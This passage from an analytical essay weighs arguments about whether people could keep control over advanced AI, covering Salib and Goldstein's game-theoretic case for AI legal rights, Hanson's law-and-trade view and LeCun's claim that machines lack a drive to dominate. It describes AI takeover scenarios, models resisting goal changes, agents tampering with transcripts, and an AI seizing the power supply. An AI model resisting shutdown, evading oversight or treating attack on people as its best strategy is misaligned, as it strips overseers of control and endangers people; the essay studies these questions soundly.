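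One argument that people would keep control distinguishes intelligence from power. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that small intellectual advantages can bring large practical ones. People have aircraft, for example, because they were clever enough to invent them. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if matching one firing took 1,000 transistor operations, AI could think 10,000 times faster than a person. Faster thinking wouldn't shorten a vaccine trial, but a system that argued well enough might persuade someone to give it a password.

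Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did, which counts slightly against this prediction. But the sums were tiny, and few people would feel harmed by donating them.

Observing what supervisors do would test their picture better. It would gain support if organisations that used more AI also employed more people with the time and authority to reject its decisions, and if those people kept finding and correcting mistakes. It would be weaker if supervisors came to approve nearly everything while independent audits still found serious errors.

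### Law and trade

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) asks readers to imagine that they have to leave their country and choose another. They would want a place where others valued their skills, sold them good things cheaply and didn't rob them. They would hardly look for a country of weak and stupid people, or study surveys of its people's values. Hanson would choose future robots the same way. He wants them to be capable and law-abiding, and cares much less about what they want, as long as they get it by trading under a law that both sides accept. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he notes that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace between people who look, talk and act differently.

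Machines would need a reason to obey that law. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to look for one. They consider AI systems of roughly human ability that can plan ahead and have some goals people don't share. Under present law such a system is property, so its owner may delete or retrain it, and the police and courts would side with the owner if it resisted. The table gives their scores for the possible outcomes, with the AI's first and people's second. "Attack" includes switching off or retraining the AI, as well as anything the AI might do to leave people permanently unable to act.

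| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people leave the AI alone, it scores 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If people attack, it scores 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. It does better by attacking in either case, and so do people. Both therefore attack and score 1,000, although they would have scored 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

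Threats of punishment wouldn't help, because the AI already expects its owner to delete it. A legal right not to be deleted might not help either. Such a right burdens people without directly benefiting them, so the AI has reason to doubt they would respect it for long. The two sides couldn't simply sign a peace treaty, since after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. If each trade is worth 3 to both sides, then 1,667 trades are worth

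1,667 × 3 = 5,001

to each of them, which is more than the 5,000 either could get from a surprise attack. An attack would also put an end to the trading, so both sides now do best by keeping the peace.

This result is more fragile than it looks. If either side expects an attack, it still does better to attack than to wait, so the law would have to convince each of them that the other meant to trade. The calculation also treats a distant trade as being worth as much as the next one. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean that more trades were necessary. But suppose each trade is worth 0.1% less to the AI than the one before, because it prefers to be paid sooner or fears that people will turn on it. Even an endless series of trades is then worth only

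3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000,

and the AI does better to attack. Trade keeps the peace in this model only if it is frequent, profitable and secure enough.

Property rights would also let AI systems grow rich, and they could spend the money on weapons or on making themselves more capable. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their affairs private. They suggest that an AI should keep its other rights only if it doesn't use its wealth to become more dangerous to people. This scheme would work only if somebody could notice what the AI systems were buying and stop them.

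### What happens when people have little to offer

Trade can continue even if machines do everything better than people. Suppose an AI can repair its own servers by steering a robot, but the repair takes computing time that could otherwise earn the AI $500. A human technician is slower and charges $200, so the AI gains $300 by hiring her. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it depends on what else the AI could do with its computing time. If the AI gets better at its other work and the same computing time earns it $5,000, the technician can charge more.

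The outcome depends heavily on which resource is scarce. The technician doesn't need computer chips to live, so an AI that is short of chips can still support her. But she needs energy for food and heating. If the AI is short of energy, and supporting her for a day uses 30 kilowatt-hours while the robot's repair uses five, it will have the robot do the repair. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI in this position would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope that a very capable AI would end the shortage, for instance by helping to build fusion reactors.

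Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. If chips become so plentiful that an AI would lose only $5 in earnings by doing a repair itself, it won't pay a technician more than $5 to do it.

Hanson has a different answer for the time when machines are vastly more capable than people. He compares people in that world to pensioners choosing a country to retire to. Pensioners have few skills to sell, but they can live well on their savings if their neighbours respect property. If the machines keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects people's property, they have a reason not to weaken it by robbing people. In a very rich world, a small share of the wealth could pay for a comfortable life.

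But a legal system can protect some owners and rob others. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted wealthy Jewish merchants because it could take their assets. This badly damaged Portugal's trade, but the king and nobles could do little about it. A society can benefit from a group's property rights while somebody powerful within it benefits more from ignoring them. The table can't represent this, because it treats all AI systems as one player.

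Peace might also come on very poor terms. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy a fifth of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning what is left. Each can expect

0.5 × 0.8 = 40%

of the original total, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. Now suppose the AI's chance of winning is 95%. It can expect 76% from a war, and people can expect 4%. Both still prefer a deal, but the deal might leave people with barely more than 4%. If the AI could win at almost no cost and had no use for human labour, it would have no reason to make a deal at all. Salib and Goldstein accept that legal rights would make no difference to a machine like that.

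The argument from law is that courts and the machines' own interests would still effectively check machines even if people couldn't supervise their decisions. If so, the fourth step in the case for domination doesn't follow from the third. This is plausible with AGI. If a machine would lose valuable trade by mistreating people, it can't interfere with them without consequence, which reduces domination on Pettit's theory. The check disappears once people have nothing the machines need that they could withhold, or once the judges and police are machines that people can't overrule.

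Most of the evidence that trade brings peace comes from dealings between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis became more likely to vote for peace after they were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares. But people have roughly equal abilities, so neither finding shows what happens when one partner has little to offer. A more informative test would let AI agents break contracts with partners who couldn't punish them. The argument would gain support if the agents kept their word anyway, and if people's wages stayed above the cost of living in jobs that machines already did better and more cheaply.

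A reply to Hanson, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, points out that a machine that wanted people to be happy would in principle be far better for them than one that only traded with them. It would look after people who had nothing to sell. Those people would then depend on its goodwill, and Sparrow objects to that kind of dependence.

### Machines without a drive to dominate

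Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks people wrongly expect machines to have human ambitions. In a 2019 essay, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't create a wish to dominate. In their view, people have that wish because they evolved as social animals, and high rank helped them survive and have children. Machines have no such history, and engineers needn't build the wish into them. Salib and Goldstein call LeCun the one notable dissenter among the leaders of the top AI laboratories, the rest of whom think advanced AI poses dangers on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war.

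Some AI agents seem to lack a survival instinct. GPT-5-mini's agents let themselves die in Emergence AI's simulated town, and a short note about duty persuaded most agents in Rehm's fishery to approve their own removal.

However, a machine can acquire human habits without evolving, because it learns from what people have written. The hostile "Sydney" character spread to other companies' models in this way. A machine may also resist people because it has a job to finish. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. It doesn't care about rank, but it can't find more primes if somebody switches it off, and it could find more if it had everyone else's computers. They cite tests in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals. LeCun could reply that engineers should also give machines other goals, such as accepting shutdown, and that an AI that resists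 is badly designed. That is reasonable, but it makes safety depend on good engineering, whereas he originally argued that intelligence alone poses no such threat.

Even if LeCun is right, drift remains possible because it doesn't require machines to have ambition. His argument contradicts the fifth step if that step means that machines would seize power over people. It doesn't apply to the first three steps, and the fourth doesn't depend on the machine's motives.

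A machine's lack of ambition would still matter, because a machine with no goals of its own would leave power with its owner, and one that didn't mind losing its position wouldn't fight to keep it. Citizens who wanted to take a ministry back from such a machine would have to overcome only their own dependence on it, which is much easier than defeating an ASI.

Researchers can test LeCun's view by giving capable agents long tasks and ordering them to stop halfway. His case would be stronger if agents reliably stopped, even when they believed nobody was watching, and weaker if they hid copies of themselves or altered the records. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to tamper with their transcripts, which counts against his view, although it doesn't show that they wanted to rule anyone.

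Drift needs a different test, like the earlier one of running a hospital for a month with its ASI disconnected. A cooperative system's lack of ambition would be a real safeguard only if an office's staff could take over from it within a few weeks. Otherwise, the office would have lost control of its decisions to the system, even though the system had never tried to keep them.
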